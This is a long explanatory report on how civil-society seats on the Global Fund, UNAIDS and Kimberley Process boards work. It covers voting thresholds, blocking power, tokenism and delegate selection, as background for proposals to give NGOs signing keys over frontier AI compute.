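# Civil-society seats on multistakeholder governance bodies and how they fared

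## What a civil-society seat can do: speak, vote or block

Several international bodies give non-governmental organisations (NGOs) a formal place beside governments, funders and companies. The oldest places discussed here date from the 1990s. Their record is relevant to what NGOs could do if they held one of the keys needed to authorise the use of frontier AI compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run the most advanced AI models.

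A compute key is a cryptographic signing key whose holder's approval counts towards authorising a use of particular AI chips or a change in their rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposed chips that could enforce such rules. Parties ranging from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could set the rules. Giving an NGO a key would add a holder from outside government and business.

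A multistakeholder body seats governments, companies, funders and civil society together under written rules. Civil society here means organised groups outside government and business, such as NGOs, patient networks and campaign groups. The three best-known multistakeholder bodies are the Global Fund, which finances work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria; UNAIDS, the United Nations' joint programme on HIV; and the Kimberley Process, under which governments certify rough diamonds to keep stones that finance rebel wars out of the trade.

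Of the Global Fund, UNAIDS and the Kimberley Process, only the Global Fund gives civil society votes, three of the twenty on its board under its bylaws (Global Fund, 2022). Five NGOs sit on the UNAIDS board, but they cannot vote or take part in formal decisions, according to UNAIDS's *Modus Operandi of the Programme Coordinating Board* (2020). The Kimberley Process invites civil society to its plenary meetings as an observer, on the same terms as the diamond industry, under its core document, the *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (2008). The UN Secretary-General proposed in September 2025 to close UNAIDS by the end of 2026, but its board chose in October 2026 to keep it as a smaller hub, according to Cullinan's *UNAIDS Board Rejects ‘Sunsetting’, Opting Instead For Transformation* (2026).

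### Four kinds of right

A seat can carry a right to observe, to speak and draft, to vote, or to block, and many seats combine several of these.

Observers sit in the room, read the papers and hear who argued for what. At UNAIDS, five NGOs hold seats, and any NGO may apply to observe. Observers there pay for their own travel and may speak on matters of particular concern to them when the chair invites them. To propose a decision point, they have to work through someone who has a seat. Observers gain mostly knowledge, and its value depends on whether they may share it. In the Kimberley Process, observers and governments alike must keep discussions of a country's compliance strictly confidential, so an NGO that hears damaging information in the room is not supposed to repeat it outside.

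The right to speak and draft lets a seat-holder shape the text that others will decide on. Kimberley NGOs are called observers, but the Kimberley Process' *Rules of Procedure of Meetings of the Plenary* (2003) let them speak in debate, propose agenda items and submit written proposals and amendments. UNAIDS observers can do much less, so comparing seats requires reading the rules of procedure as well as the titles. The five NGOs on the UNAIDS board have a different advantage, a place on its Bureau, the small group that prepares the agenda and recommends how much time each item gets.

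The review *Civil society in global health policymaking* found that civil society could not formally vote at the World Health Organization, the World Bank or UNAIDS. Where civil society does have a vote, it can matter even when nobody calls for one. Delegations to the Global Fund's board aim for consensus or something very close to it, and vote when differences remain, according to a guide to board meetings by GFAN (2025), a network of Global Fund campaigners. The other delegations therefore have some reason to satisfy a delegation that could vote no before the board reaches a vote.

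Blocking is the power to stop a decision, alone or with a few allies. It may come from an explicit veto, but more often comes from the decision rule. Under consensus, any member entitled to object can stop a decision, so the power to block depends mainly on who has that right. Kimberley's rules define consensus as the absence of a formal objection from any Participant present. The Participants are the member governments, so any of them can stop a decision but an NGO cannot. Human Rights Watch (2016), explaining why it would not join the scheme in any capacity, pointed out that a single member can block action against another that breaks the rules. The same rule helps explain why governments have not agreed on a broader definition of a conflict diamond. Their plenary in New Delhi ended without one in December 2026, according to IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond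 Definition*, and the existing definition has barely changed since 2003.

Blocking a decision preserves whatever happens by default. In the Kimberley case, diamonds go on moving under the old definition when a change is blocked, so blocking serves whoever is content with that definition. With a compute key, blocking could have the opposite effect. Petrie and colleagues list, among other mechanisms, a chip that needs an unexpired licence to run certain computations. If issuing the licence required an NGO's signature, the NGO could stop the work by refusing to sign, but if the signature were needed only to tighten the rules, refusing would leave everything running.

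### One seat under three rules

Take a board of ten members: six governments, two companies and two NGOs. One of the NGOs opposes a proposal that the other nine members support.

When a board decides by consensus, an NGO with a seat can block a proposal by objecting to it. This gives the NGO the same blocking power as any government on the board, but every other member can also block proposals the NGO supports.

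Under simple majority the proposal needs six votes, and the governments can supply all six. The blocking minority, which is the smallest number of votes that can stop a decision, is five. Even with the support of the other NGO and both companies, our NGO would have only four. Its vote matters more when the governments split. If four of them support a proposal and two oppose it, the companies and the NGOs decide the outcome.

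A group threshold requires a minimum number of votes from each group as well as a minimum total. Suppose a board of six governments, two companies and two NGOs now requires six votes in all, including more than half of each group. Both NGOs must then vote in favour, so one NGO can defeat a proposal that the other nine members support. A single government can no longer block a proposal, because four of the six governments are enough to pass it and three would have to refuse.

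The seat is one of ten in all three cases. The effect of the third rule also depends on how the groups are drawn. If the two NGOs are grouped with the six governments, that group's threshold becomes five votes out of eight, which the governments can reach without either NGO. The NGO then loses its veto, although it keeps its vote and the board keeps a group threshold. This matters in practice at the Global Fund, where the three civil-society seats share a voting group with seven developing-country seats.

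### Who fills the seat

A right to speak, vote or block is of little use to civil society if someone else picks the person who exercises it. Independence is best protected when a constituency, a group of similar members that shares one or more seats, chooses its own representative. At the Global Fund, each constituency decides its own selection process, taking into account any minimum standards the board sets.

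UNAIDS adds a second step. The NGOs choose their own delegation from organisations that have certain formal links with the UN or appear on a roster of NGOs working on HIV, and the whole board then formally approves the result. UNAIDS's *Composition of the PCB NGO Delegation* (2023) reports that the Indian Drug Users Forum gave up its place in November 2022, too late for a replacement before the December meeting. The board approved the delegation with one place empty, and the NGO delegation itself ran the search for a successor in early 2023. The board's control seems light here, but the approval rule gives governments a say over which NGOs sit on the board with them, and a body under more strain could use it more forcefully.

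*Civil society participation in global public private partnerships for health* found that some of the largest health partnerships have civil-society board members elected from constituencies, one of which had 472 member organisations. Most partnerships, though, recruited these members as individuals, with vague selection criteria or none. Someone recruited this way may be excellent, but no organised group can instruct them, hold them to account or replace them.

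NGOs also differ from affected communities, the people who live with the problem that a body deals with, such as people living with HIV or residents of mining areas. The two overlap, but an NGO may have professional staff and a head office far from the people it speaks about, and its interests can differ from theirs. The Global Fund's board separates them. It has one seat for NGOs from developing countries, one for NGOs from developed countries, and a third for an NGO representative who is living with HIV or comes from a community living with tuberculosis or malaria. The third seat appears as "Communities" in *Constituencies*, the Global Fund's current list of seats. Its delegation began without a vote and gained one by 2004, according to *A concept in flux*, a study of accountability in global health.

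### Signs of a token seat

Tokenism means giving someone a seat that lends a body legitimacy but carries no influence over its decisions. The idea owes much to Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation in Model Cities, a federal programme for poor urban districts. Her *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) sets out eight rungs. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, are not participation. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, are degrees of tokenism. Citizens have power only on the top three, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control. Boards that give poor residents a minority of the seats belong under placation, because the majority can outvote them. But residents in Philadelphia reached partnership with only five of eleven seats, because no plan could go to the city council until the two sides had settled their differences.

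Influence is hard to observe directly, and both the seat holder and the body that granted the seat have reasons to exaggerate it, but five signs of influence are easier to check.

The most obvious limit on a civil-society seat is the lack of a vote, but this alone doesn't determine much. A non-voting member with drafting rights and a place on the agenda committee may achieve more than a member with one vote in twenty.

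Late papers can also limit what a civil-society seat can do. Under the Kimberley Process rules, documents should reach governments and observers at least three weeks before a plenary, and the meeting does not consider late ones unless it decides to. UNAIDS promises its agenda sixty days ahead and the background documents "as soon as possible thereafter", a much looser commitment. An outsider can compare the dates on the documents with the date of the meeting. Arnstein reported that some residents in Model Cities were not even getting copies of the official material they were supposed to review.

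What a seat can do also depends on money. UNAIDS pays travel and daily expenses for one representative of each of its five NGOs, which removes the most obvious barrier, but funding for the work between meetings is less secure. According to Devex's *UNAIDS funding shortfall disrupts NGO work*, the programme's money troubles threatened NGOs' role in shaping its work. A right to expenses is also not enough if members don't know about it. Most of the Model Cities residents did not know that they could claim back the cost of transport and babysitting.

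A fourth sign is that others settle decisions beforehand, in meetings that leave out the seat-holder. Nearly every board does some of its business in advance. GFAN describes Global Fund delegations meeting before the board to understand one another's positions and sometimes to redraft decisions, and an NGO that takes part in those meetings may be most effective in them. *A concept in flux* records claims that small groups of powerful states have used formal and informal channels to get their way at the Global Fund, though it calls the quality of deliberation there difficult to assess. Arnstein's evidence is firmer. Evaluators of Model Cities found that city staff made most of the major planning decisions, which policy boards then approved as a formality.

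The last sign, that the seat has never changed a decision, comes closest to the definition of tokenism and is the hardest to establish. One can compare a draft with the adopted text to find amendments that came from civil society, or look for objections that led others to withdraw a proposal. But a proposal that nobody dared to make leaves no record, and governments sometimes adopt an NGO's wording because they wanted it anyway. A long run of recorded objections with no effect is strong evidence of a token seat. A run of unanimous decisions is harder to interpret, because civil society may have influenced the decisions, agreed with them or given up objecting.

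### From observer to veto

Civil society observes in the Kimberley Process, speaks at UNAIDS and votes at the Global Fund. It has stronger rights in two other bodies. The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, which sets rules for disclosing revenue from oil, gas and mining, counts votes by group, and the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, gives each of its chambers a veto. This section compares these five because their rights range from observing to vetoing, not because they succeeded. The comparison helps show what a seat-holder gains with each further right, but it cannot give a success rate for civil-society seats in general. None of the five had to decide about secret work at the speed of a commercial race. Bodies that oversee security contractors and internet surveillance come closer on secrecy, and the AI bodies that already seat civil society come closer on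 subject, though the AI bodies have a much shorter record.

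## The Global Fund board: three votes out of twenty

Civil society has three of the twenty votes on the Global Fund's board, and they count within a group of ten. The fund's bylaws divide the voting seats into two equal groups. The donor group has eight seats for donor governments, one for companies and one for private foundations. The implementer group has seven seats for developing countries, where the fund's grants go, and three for civil society, held by the Communities, Developing Country NGO and Developed Country NGO delegations. Eight more members sit on the board without a vote, including the Chair, the Vice-Chair, the executive director and a representative of UNAIDS.

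The bylaws list five seats under "civil society and the private sector", but the company and foundation seats vote with the donors. According to the Global Fund's current board list, *Members*, Anil Padavatan of Global Action for Trans Equality holds the Communities seat, Anushiya Karunanithy of the Malaysian AIDS Council holds the Developing Country NGO seat, and Catherine Connor of the Elizabeth Glaser Pediatric AIDS Foundation holds the Developed Country NGO seat. Connor's alternate, who can stand in for her at meetings, is Katy Kydd Wright, the director of the campaigners' network GFAN. GFAN staff also attend board meetings as guests of the board's leadership and meet allies there, so one of the three civil-society seats has close access to a lobbying operation.

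### How the third vote came about

Early in 2004 the board had eighteen voting members, nine in each group, and NGOs held two of the implementers' nine votes. The Communities delegation joined in discussions but could not vote. Rivers (2004) reported in *Board Decisions Regarding Governance* that more and more board members were unhappy about this. In March the board asked its governance committee to work out how the delegation could become a voting member.

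Two designs circulated informally. The simpler one gave a vote to the Communities delegation and, for balance, another to a new donor, creating two groups of ten. The other created three groups of seven: donor governments, recipient governments, and a civil-society group containing the two NGO delegations, the Communities delegation, companies, foundations and two unallocated seats. A decision would have needed four votes from each group.

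On 30 June 2004, the Global Fund board gave the Communities delegation a vote with immediate effect (Global Fund, *Voting Rights for Communities*, 2004). In the same decision, it promised to add a donor seat to balance it once enough new donor money came in. The board later amended its bylaws to raise the number of donor seats from seven to eight (Global Fund, *Board Decisions*).

The third vote mattered more than a step from two to three suggests. Four opponents can block a decision in a group of nine, where two thirds is six votes, and in a group of ten, where it takes seven. If the two-thirds rule already applied to the groups of nine, the two NGO votes needed two allies to block a decision, while three votes needed only one. The design with three groups would also have let the three seats block with one ally, but it would have made it easier for them to pass decisions. One ally would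 have given them the four votes needed to carry their own group, whereas today they need four allies.

At the March meeting the board also elected Hélène Rossert, who held the Developed Country NGO seat, as Vice-Chair. She was the first person from outside government to hold either of the top two posts. According to Rivers, most people expected the other candidate, India's health minister Sushma Swaraj, to get more votes. Swaraj withdrew just before the ballot, calling for unity, and the board elected Rossert unanimously.

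### Seven votes to pass, four to block

When consensus fails, any voting member can call a vote, and the motion then needs a two-thirds majority of those present in each group. If all ten implementers are present, seven must vote yes, so four can block. The three civil-society delegations therefore need one ally from the seven developing-country seats to block a motion. Donor votes do not count toward those four, so if the three civil-society delegations and three donors voted no, the motion would still pass with six of the twenty members against it.

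Absent members do not count toward the total. With nine implementers present, a motion needs six of their votes, so blocking it still takes four. With eight present it also needs six, so the three civil-society delegations can block it on their own. The same is true with seven or six present, and the board needs at least six members from each group to do business. Such gaps should be rare, because members can send their alternates. Abstentions matter more, because the rule as written counts everyone present, whether or not they vote. A developing-country member who does not want to vote against a donor could therefore help to block a motion by abstaining.

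The board can also act on a "no-objection" basis, including by email, in which case a motion passes unless four members of one group object. Silence counts as consent, even from a member who missed the message. A motion *not* to make a funding commitment is harder to block, because it passes unless four members of each group object. Four donors can therefore stop a grant under this procedure, but implementers can block a refusal only if four donors also object. This is awkward for delegations whose members often depend on the grants.

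### How often three votes decide

One way to measure a bloc's voting power is to calculate how often it would change the result if everyone else voted at random. If each of the other seven implementer seats votes yes or no by coin toss, there are 2⁷ = 128 equally likely combinations of votes.

If the three civil-society seats vote yes, their group needs four more yes votes to reach seven. At least four of the other seven seats vote yes in 64 of the 128 possible combinations of their votes. If the three vote no, the group reaches seven only when all the others vote yes, which happens in one combination. The three seats therefore decide their group's result when four, five or six of the others vote yes, which happens in 63 of the 128 combinations, or 49%. A single seat voting alone decides the result only when exactly six of the other nine vote yes, which happens in 84 of 512 combinations,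 or 16%.

The bloc's power is mostly the power to block motions. If the other members of its group vote at random, a motion that the three oppose passes the group less than 1% of the time, while one they support passes half the time. The motion must also pass the donor group. If the ten donor seats voted at random too, they would produce the seven yes votes needed in 17% of cases (176 of 1,024), and the three civil-society seats would decide the final outcome only about 8% of the time.

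The 49% figure is useful for comparing voting rules, but it is a poor estimate of how often civil society gets its way at the Global Fund because it assumes that board members vote at random. In practice, committees discuss most proposals before the board sees them, staff revise them, and delegations look for consensus, so a motion that reaches a vote usually has wide support. When all seven of the other implementers are in favour, the three civil-society votes change nothing. Those three votes decide the outcome only when four, five or six of the seven vote yes, which happens less often when the developing-country seats vote together because of shared interests.

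A better guide is who might cast the fourth vote. Senior officials hold some of the developing-country seats, including South Africa's deputy health minister and the top civil servant in the Maldives' health ministry, but not all of them. Aida Kurtović, who works for the health organisation Management Sciences for Health, holds the seat for Eastern Europe and Central Asia. A consultant to the Pan American Health Organization holds the Latin American and Caribbean seat, and a Tunisian hospital doctor holds the Eastern Mediterranean one. NGOs may find people with these backgrounds easier to win over than a ministry, although under the bylaws they are meant to represent their constituencies, not themselves. The two African seats talk to civil society on the margins of board meetings, according to the African Constituency Bureau's *Africa's Voice at the 55th Global Fund Board Meeting*, but they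 use those talks to press for stronger country leadership. In practice that often means more government control, on which they and the NGOs can disagree.

### Choosing an executive director

The power to block a decision is weakest when the board chooses the executive director, who runs the fund's staff. Under the procedure in a Global Fund (2026) paper, members rank the finalists by points over several rounds, and the lowest-scoring candidate drops out each time. The last one left faces a yes-or-no vote under the usual rule of two thirds in each group. If that vote fails, the candidate stays in and the threshold falls, in up to three steps. The table assumes that all twenty members are present.

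| Vote on the final candidate | Yes votes needed | No votes that block | Allies the three civil-society seats need |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 of 10 in each group | 4 in one group | 1 implementer |
| Second | 14 of 20, with 6 of 10 in each group | 5 in one group, or 7 in all | 2 implementers, or any 4 members |
| Third | 14 of 20 | 7 | any 4 members |
| Fourth | 11 of 20 | 10 | any 7 members |

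A small group can therefore delay a candidate but not block one. The board approved these steps in October 2017, before a vote, so that members would judge the steps on their merits and not by which candidate they favoured.

The board appointed Mark Dybul, who had run the fund from 2013 to 2017, as executive director in October 2026. He had strong backing from the US administration, according to *Global Fund Appoints Mark Dybul As Executive Director* (Sassmannshausen, 2026). The four losing finalists included the head of Save the Children's US arm. Ballots are anonymous and the fund's lawyers keep them confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the civil-society delegations supported Dybul.

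### Has civil society used its block?

The board's minutes mostly attribute views to "some constituencies" or "several Board members", and a threat made in a preparatory meeting leaves no public record. Outsiders can therefore trace what the civil-society delegations asked for and what followed more easily than how they voted. The Developing Country NGO delegation publishes reports on board meetings for groups that did not attend, and neither its May 2025 report nor its July 2026 report describes a blocked vote.

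An early dispute suggests some limits to what these votes could achieve. In November 2004 the Bush administration was pressing the board to delay new grants, and The Advocate (2004) reported that AIDS activists and HIV-positive people around the world condemned the effort. In the same week Congress voted to cut the US pledge for 2005 to $350 million, almost $200 million less than the year before. By then civil society had three votes on the board, and Rossert was serving a one-year term as Vice-Chair, but the board still agreed to a five-month delay. Blocking decisions would have been of little use in any case, because a group that wants new grants needs the board to act, while the United States could send less money.

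### Preparation and debate

Much of a delegation's influence depends on what it can do before a vote. The most detailed evidence on this is *The Global Fund 2023-24 Governance Performance Assessment* (2024), a draft report by Morrow Sodali, consultants the fund hired. They surveyed 128 people, interviewed 49 and watched the board meet in November 2023. They judged the board effective overall and its governance much stronger than five years earlier.

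The consultants also found that donor delegations typically have dedicated teams to read and summarise the papers and help draft statements. Implementer delegations usually don't, even with funding from the Global Fund. The papers are long and don't highlight the main choices well, so a delegation without staff must spend more time working out what the board is deciding. The consultants linked this gap in resources to a perception that implementers are less vocal in meetings.

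Both groups nevertheless told the consultants that they could take part in decisions in a balanced way. The highest-scoring statement in the survey was "My constituency effectively contributes and participates in Board meetings", averaging 1.31 on a scale from −2 to 2. People were rating their own delegations, which is a reason to discount the score. The consultants also reported on the implementers as one group, so their findings do not distinguish NGO delegations from health ministries with small budgets.

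The board was weaker at debate. Members mostly read out prepared statements, even after the Chair and Vice-Chair asked them several times not to, and only a handful of delegations responded to what others had said. Members' comfort with challenging one another scored 0.39. Open discussion had moved to retreats and other informal settings, which implementers tended to like better than donors did. A small delegation may do well in such settings if it can get people there, but outsiders can't see what it gains.

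Members were especially reluctant to discuss trade-offs. The fund had costed its strategy for 2023 to 2028 on the assumption that donors would pledge $18 billion. They pledged $15.7 billion, but the board left the strategy's priorities as they were. One respondent complained that the strategy "adds new priorities or intensifies existing ones, but nothing is deprioritised". Board members gave themselves 0.88 for guiding how the strategy was carried out, while the staff carrying it out gave them 0.29. This should worry civil society in particular, because if the board does not rank its priorities, the staff have to, and board members get no vote on the ranking.

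The statement that members put the fund's interests ahead of their constituencies' came last in the survey, at 0.07. Under the bylaws, members represent their constituencies but must also act in good faith in the fund's best interests. A delegation that blocked a budget to protect its members' programmes could expect other board members to remind it of its duty to the fund.

### The cuts of 2025

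Donor funding became much less certain from February 2025, and in May the fund began taking money back from grants that were already running. This reduced country budgets by $1.4 billion, according to the Global Fund's *Meeting Report 54th Board Meeting* (2026).

The staff ran the exercise. The Developing Country NGO Delegation's *Key Outcomes from the 53rd Global Fund Board Meeting* reports that staff invited the board that May "to provide input" on how to withdraw the money, reset priorities within the grants, and speed up approval of the revised versions. The only substantive decision that the delegation lists from the meeting narrowed the role of the Technical Review Panel, the independent experts who assess grant applications. The power to block was of little use because the cuts did not come to the board as a motion that four implementers could vote down.

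The delegation argued about the process instead. It wanted civil society and communities to take part in each country's decisions through the full Country Coordinating Mechanism, the national committee that oversees the fund's grants. It asked the staff to tell governments that community programmes count as lifesaving and that the cuts did not justify dropping local groups. It also asked what "lifesaving" now meant, since the definition would decide which programmes survived.

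The NGOs got some of what they had asked for. According to the fund's public statement after the meeting, the board had insisted on meaningful engagement with civil society and communities, and on clear criteria for the cuts. The staff promised consistent communication with the whole of each national committee. The promises to explore support for committees with poor records on engagement and to consider extra monitoring were weaker. Many other delegations had made the same requests, so the NGOs cannot take sole credit. The staff sent instructions to countries on 16 May, about a week after the meeting, and expected community representatives to consult their members within tight deadlines.

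By February 2026 some board members were saying that the cuts had fallen disproportionately on the marginalised groups most at risk from the three diseases. Others warned that community consultation in national committees could be tokenistic. The minutes contain no figures for either point, but they show that the promises of May 2025 had not resolved the concerns of the delegations that had asked for them.

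### Direct funding for community groups

Civil society had been demanding direct funding for community groups for some time, and the Communities delegation had circulated a paper on it before the May 2025 meeting. At the February meeting, the board's 54th, some members asked the staff to explain the fund's approach and called for direct funding designed for community-led organisations. They argued that money passing through government-linked channels gives such groups too little protection in countries that restrict them. This matters, for instance, for groups of sex workers or gay men in countries that criminalise their members.

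The staff resisted, saying that long-term direct funding from abroad could discourage governments from paying for community services and leave the groups more exposed when the money stopped. They also said that going around the national committees had led to backlash and fragmentation in the past. They preferred to build incentives into each country's funding. In emergencies, a Rapid Community Protection Fund would help for up to three months, and only where other mechanisms had failed. Members strongly supported the fund, but several said it was not enough.

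The staff's argument is stronger where a government might take over the cost than where the groups need protection because of their government. Several members similarly noted that some governments are less ready than others to pay for community services, and that law and politics matter as much as income. The staff conceded that their approach would not succeed in every country.

To win direct funding under the voting rule, civil society would have needed seven votes in each group, including four from developing-country seats whose governments have reason to prefer that money pass through national channels. The delegations could instead have threatened to block the funding for 2027 to 2029, which was on the meeting's agenda. The board has approved $10.78 billion in country allocations for that period, 9.3% less than countries had even after the cuts of 2025. A credible threat might have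 won concessions, but the programmes waiting for the money include those that the delegations' own members run.

### A proposal sent back

The board took two substantive decisions at its 55th meeting in July 2026, according to the Developing Country NGO Delegation's *Key Outcomes from the 55 Global Fund Board Meeting* (2026). It adopted a new framework for how much risk the fund will accept, and a policy that lets countries use their own money to buy medicines through the fund's bulk purchasing system. The delegation was pleased that the framework named community systems, human rights and gender among the things a programme's success depends on. It also welcomed amendments to the purchasing policy but did not say who had proposed them.

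The staff had also proposed redesigning how the fund evaluates its work. Most delegations accepted the aim, but many across both groups worried that evaluations would become less independent. The Developing Country NGO delegation objected that the plan largely left out the Technical Review Panel, and regretted that the board had not heard from the panel. The board took no decision, and the staff agreed to revise the proposal and discuss it with three committees before bringing it back. This is about as close as the recent record comes to an objection stopping a proposal, though there was no vote and the NGOs were among many delegations that raised concerns.

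The board's discussion of its own working methods concerned civil society more directly. Members talked about shorter agendas, more work outside formal meetings and smaller delegations. Many warned against the last two unless the fund first assessed the effect on delegations with little money or technical support. Developing-country members made similar arguments, and some wanted a broader review of who sits on the board. The NGOs probably have allies on this question in their own voting group, because smaller delegations hurt anyone who cannot rely on a team of officials back home.

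The delegation worried most about countries losing funding. In the 2027 to 2029 cycle, 61 disease components in 35 countries will receive their final grants, and 21 more in 12 countries will lose support by the end of the following cycle. A disease component is the fund's support for one disease in one country. The delegation and several others told the staff to do much more to prepare the affected countries. A shortage of money is behind the timetable, and no voting rule could fix it. Donors had pledged $12.64 billion by February against a target of $18 billion, and the total had reached only $12.68 billion by July.

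### A Vice-Chair from the Communities delegation

The Communities delegation named Javier Hourcade Bellocq its board member in January 2022 for a two-year term, according to GNP+'s *Communities Delegation to the Global Fund Board appoints Mr. Javier Hourcade Bellocq* (2022). He has lived with HIV since at least 1988 and has chaired GNP+, the network of people living with HIV. On 2 June 2026, the board chose him as Vice-Chair and Erna Solberg, a former prime minister of Norway, as Chair, both for three years (Global Fund, 2026). He became Vice-Chair at the end of October 2026, during the board's 56th meeting.

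A seven-member nomination committee handled the selection, led by South Africa's deputy health minister, with the United Kingdom's Ruth Lawson as vice-chair. According to the Global Fund's *Board Leadership Selection Process Update*, the fund had also consulted every constituency on what sort of people to look for. Civil society thus had two ways to shape the choice before the board voted. The bylaws require the board's two leadership posts to alternate between the donor and implementer groups, so with a Norwegian as chair, the implementers were due the other post.

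The Vice-Chair has no vote and serves in a personal capacity, so the appointment does not give civil society a fourth vote. Padavatan casts the vote of the Communities delegation. Rossert, by contrast, was a voting member of the board when it elected her in 2004. Hourcade Bellocq gains a say in how the board works. He shares responsibility for running its meetings, which includes keeping speakers to their three minutes and encouraging delegations that have said little to speak.

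He also has some power between board meetings. The Chair and Vice-Chair can act together on the board's behalf when a matter is too urgent to wait, but they must immediately explain the urgency to the members. That could matter if donors withdraw money as abruptly as they did in 2025. If the two disagree, Solberg decides under the bylaws.

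## UNAIDS: seats on the board without a vote

NGOs have sat on the UNAIDS board without a vote since the programme began, a position similar to that of Hourcade Bellocq, who helps to run a board on which he cannot vote. UNAIDS coordinates the HIV work of eleven organisations in the United Nations system, including the World Health Organization, UNICEF and the World Bank. The UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), on which 54 governments sit, founded it by resolution in 1994 and gave NGOs seats on its governing body, the Programme Coordinating Board (PCB), in 1995. No UN programme had done this before, according to *Engagement, Evidence and Impact* (2020), a history the PCB NGO Delegation published for its 25th anniversary.

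The board has 38 seats. Governments hold 22, for rotating three-year terms, and the eleven organisations that UNAIDS calls its cosponsors have one permanent seat each. The other five belong to NGOs, one each from Africa, Asia and the Pacific, Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean, and North America. The NGOs and the cosponsors, which include the World Health Organization, have no vote.

Each NGO seat also has an alternate, making a delegation of ten. According to the PCB NGO Delegation's terms of reference (2020), a new delegate usually starts as an alternate and later takes over the main seat, so that each region always has someone who knows the procedures. The seat belongs to the delegate's organisation, which may offer a replacement if the delegate leaves early.

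The board usually meets in June and December. Members debate each item in plenary, and when they cannot agree on the text of a decision, they negotiate it in a drafting room. NGO delegates take part in both the debate and the drafting. In December 2018, the drafting continued into the early morning, according to a communiqué from the PCB NGO Delegation (2018).

The delegation also has one of the Bureau's five seats, alongside the chair, vice-chair, rapporteur and a representative of the cosponsors. The seat gives it early access to difficult matters. Minutes from UNAIDS (2019) list the delegate Alessandra Nilo at a Bureau meeting that November with the UN inspectors who had been reviewing UNAIDS. The full board discussed the inspectors' report five weeks later.

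The delegation's most useful right may be having its own agenda item. The delegation presents a report, normally once a year, on a subject it chooses and attaches draft decisions, so NGOs can write the first version of a decision even though they have no vote.

### Choosing the delegates

The delegation advertises vacancies on websites, through its networks and on social media. It checks and ranks the applications, and a panel for each region then interviews the top two candidates. Each panel has three members: a delegate from the region, a delegate from another region and someone else from civil society in the region. The panel makes a recommendation, the delegation decides, and the board approves the result. Delegates serve two years, with a possible third.

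This keeps governments out of the selection until the last step, but sitting delegates choose their successors, with one outsider on each panel. The wider constituency of HIV organisations does not elect anyone. Delegates must also work well in English, a requirement that may exclude much of civil society, according to the terms of reference, and their organisations must free them for at least ten hours a week. Even so, 108 people from 85 organisations had served by 2020. The delegation says that people living with HIV and members of the groups most at risk, such as sex workers and people who inject drugs, have always been in the majority.

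The approval step led to a dispute in December 2018. According to the official UNAIDS record, an unnamed member asked how the NGOs had picked their new delegates and proposed that future nominations include details of the organisations and the selection process. Several other members opposed anything that might compromise the delegation's independence. The delegates remembered a government stalling a decision that the board normally approved without questions. The board eventually approved the new delegates. The answers to even this modest request could help a government build a case against a sex workers' organisation or a drug users' network that it objected to.

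### Why the NGOs have no vote

The PCB NGO Delegation has asked for full voting rights several times, citing the votes that NGOs have at the Global Fund. Each request failed because of legal advice that giving a vote to anyone other than a state would require a fundamental change to the UN Charter. The delegation acknowledges this in its history but still regards the vote as an important matter of principle.

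The history does not give the lawyers' reasoning, but the Charter makes their conclusion easy to understand. Article 71 lets ECOSOC make arrangements for *consulting* NGOs. Article 70 lets UN agencies take part in the Council's deliberations without a vote, as cosponsors do on the UNAIDS board. One could argue that neither article covers the board of a jointly run programme. But if the lawyers are right, the obstacle is nearly impossible to remove, because amending the Charter requires approval by two thirds of the General Assembly and then ratification by two thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The Global Fund does not face this problem because it is a foundation under Swiss law.

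The International Labour Organization (ILO), one of the eleven cosponsors that sit on the UNAIDS board without a vote, has itself had voting members from outside government since 1919. Its constitution, originally part of the Treaty of Versailles, gives each country four delegates at the annual conference: two from the government, one for employers and one for workers. Each delegate votes individually. Governments nominate the employer and worker delegates, but they must agree the names with the country's most representative employers' organisations and unions. Adopting a labour convention takes two thirds of the votes cast, and governments have only half, so they cannot pass one on their own. The ILO kept this system when it joined the UN in 1946. A body in the UN system can therefore give votes to people who do not represent states if its own treaty says so, but UNAIDS has no treaty. It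 is based on resolutions of the UN Economic and Social Council, which the UN Charter governs.

### What the delegation changed

Most of the evidence for the delegation's influence comes from its own account of its history, in which it acknowledges that others often worked for the same results. Four cases are specific enough to examine.

In 2006 and 2007 UNAIDS was writing its first guidance on HIV and sex work. The first draft was abolitionist, meaning that it treated sex work as something to end, and the drafters had not consulted sex workers. The civil-society delegation worked with the Global Network of Sex Work Projects, which attended the board as an observer, to present evidence against the draft. UNAIDS then revised it to emphasise sex workers' economic opportunities and control over their own bodies rather than rescue.

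The delegation dates the new text to 2007, which is probably too early. According to its history, delegates also asked at both 2008 board meetings for a sex-work policy that UNAIDS had promised but not delivered, and UNAIDS published a revised guidance note in 2009. The dispute therefore seems to have lasted longer than the short account suggests. This is still the delegation's best case, because the later text took an objection to the draft into account. A vote would not have helped much, since UNAIDS staff write guidance notes.

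In 2012 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, another cosponsor, proposed to fold its global HIV programme into its division for substance misuse. The NGO delegation, which then included Matthew Southwell of the International Network of People Who Use Drugs, argued for keeping a separate HIV programme, with support from some governments, some cosponsors and the UNAIDS staff. The office kept the programme. In February 2013 it also set up and funded a civil-society group on drug use and HIV, which was still running in 2020. Because the NGOs had so many allies, it is hard to tell whether they saved the programme. They probably deserve more credit for the group, which mattered more to drug users' organisations than to anyone else on the board.

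The delegation also helped write the principles that the board repeats at the start of its decisions. By its own account, it played a key role in introducing them in December 2006, and in 2009 it persuaded the board to add non-discrimination. UNAIDS's *Report of the 46th Programme Coordinating Board Meeting* (2020) lists six principles, including the "meaningful and measurable involvement of civil society". The principles do not bind governments, but they save the delegates from arguing the same point at every meeting. A government that wants to remove people living with HIV from a decision has to explain why the decision should contradict the principles it opens with.

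The 2014 report on patents, *When rights cause wrongs*, was more divisive. It argued that intellectual property rules kept HIV medicines from people who needed them, and it led to long negotiations in plenary and in the drafting room. The board asked UNAIDS to cooperate more closely with the World Trade Organization and the World Intellectual Property Organization, and to develop further ways of lowering prices. Neither request required governments to change their patent laws. UNAIDS was slow to follow up. Four years later the delegate Aditia Taslim Lim complained that nobody in its secretariat, the programme's permanent staff, was assigned to the subject. Winnie Byanyima, who became executive director in 2019, told the board in June 2020 that she had strengthened the staff's expertise on access to medicines. By then she was campaigning for a patent-free COVID-19 vaccine.

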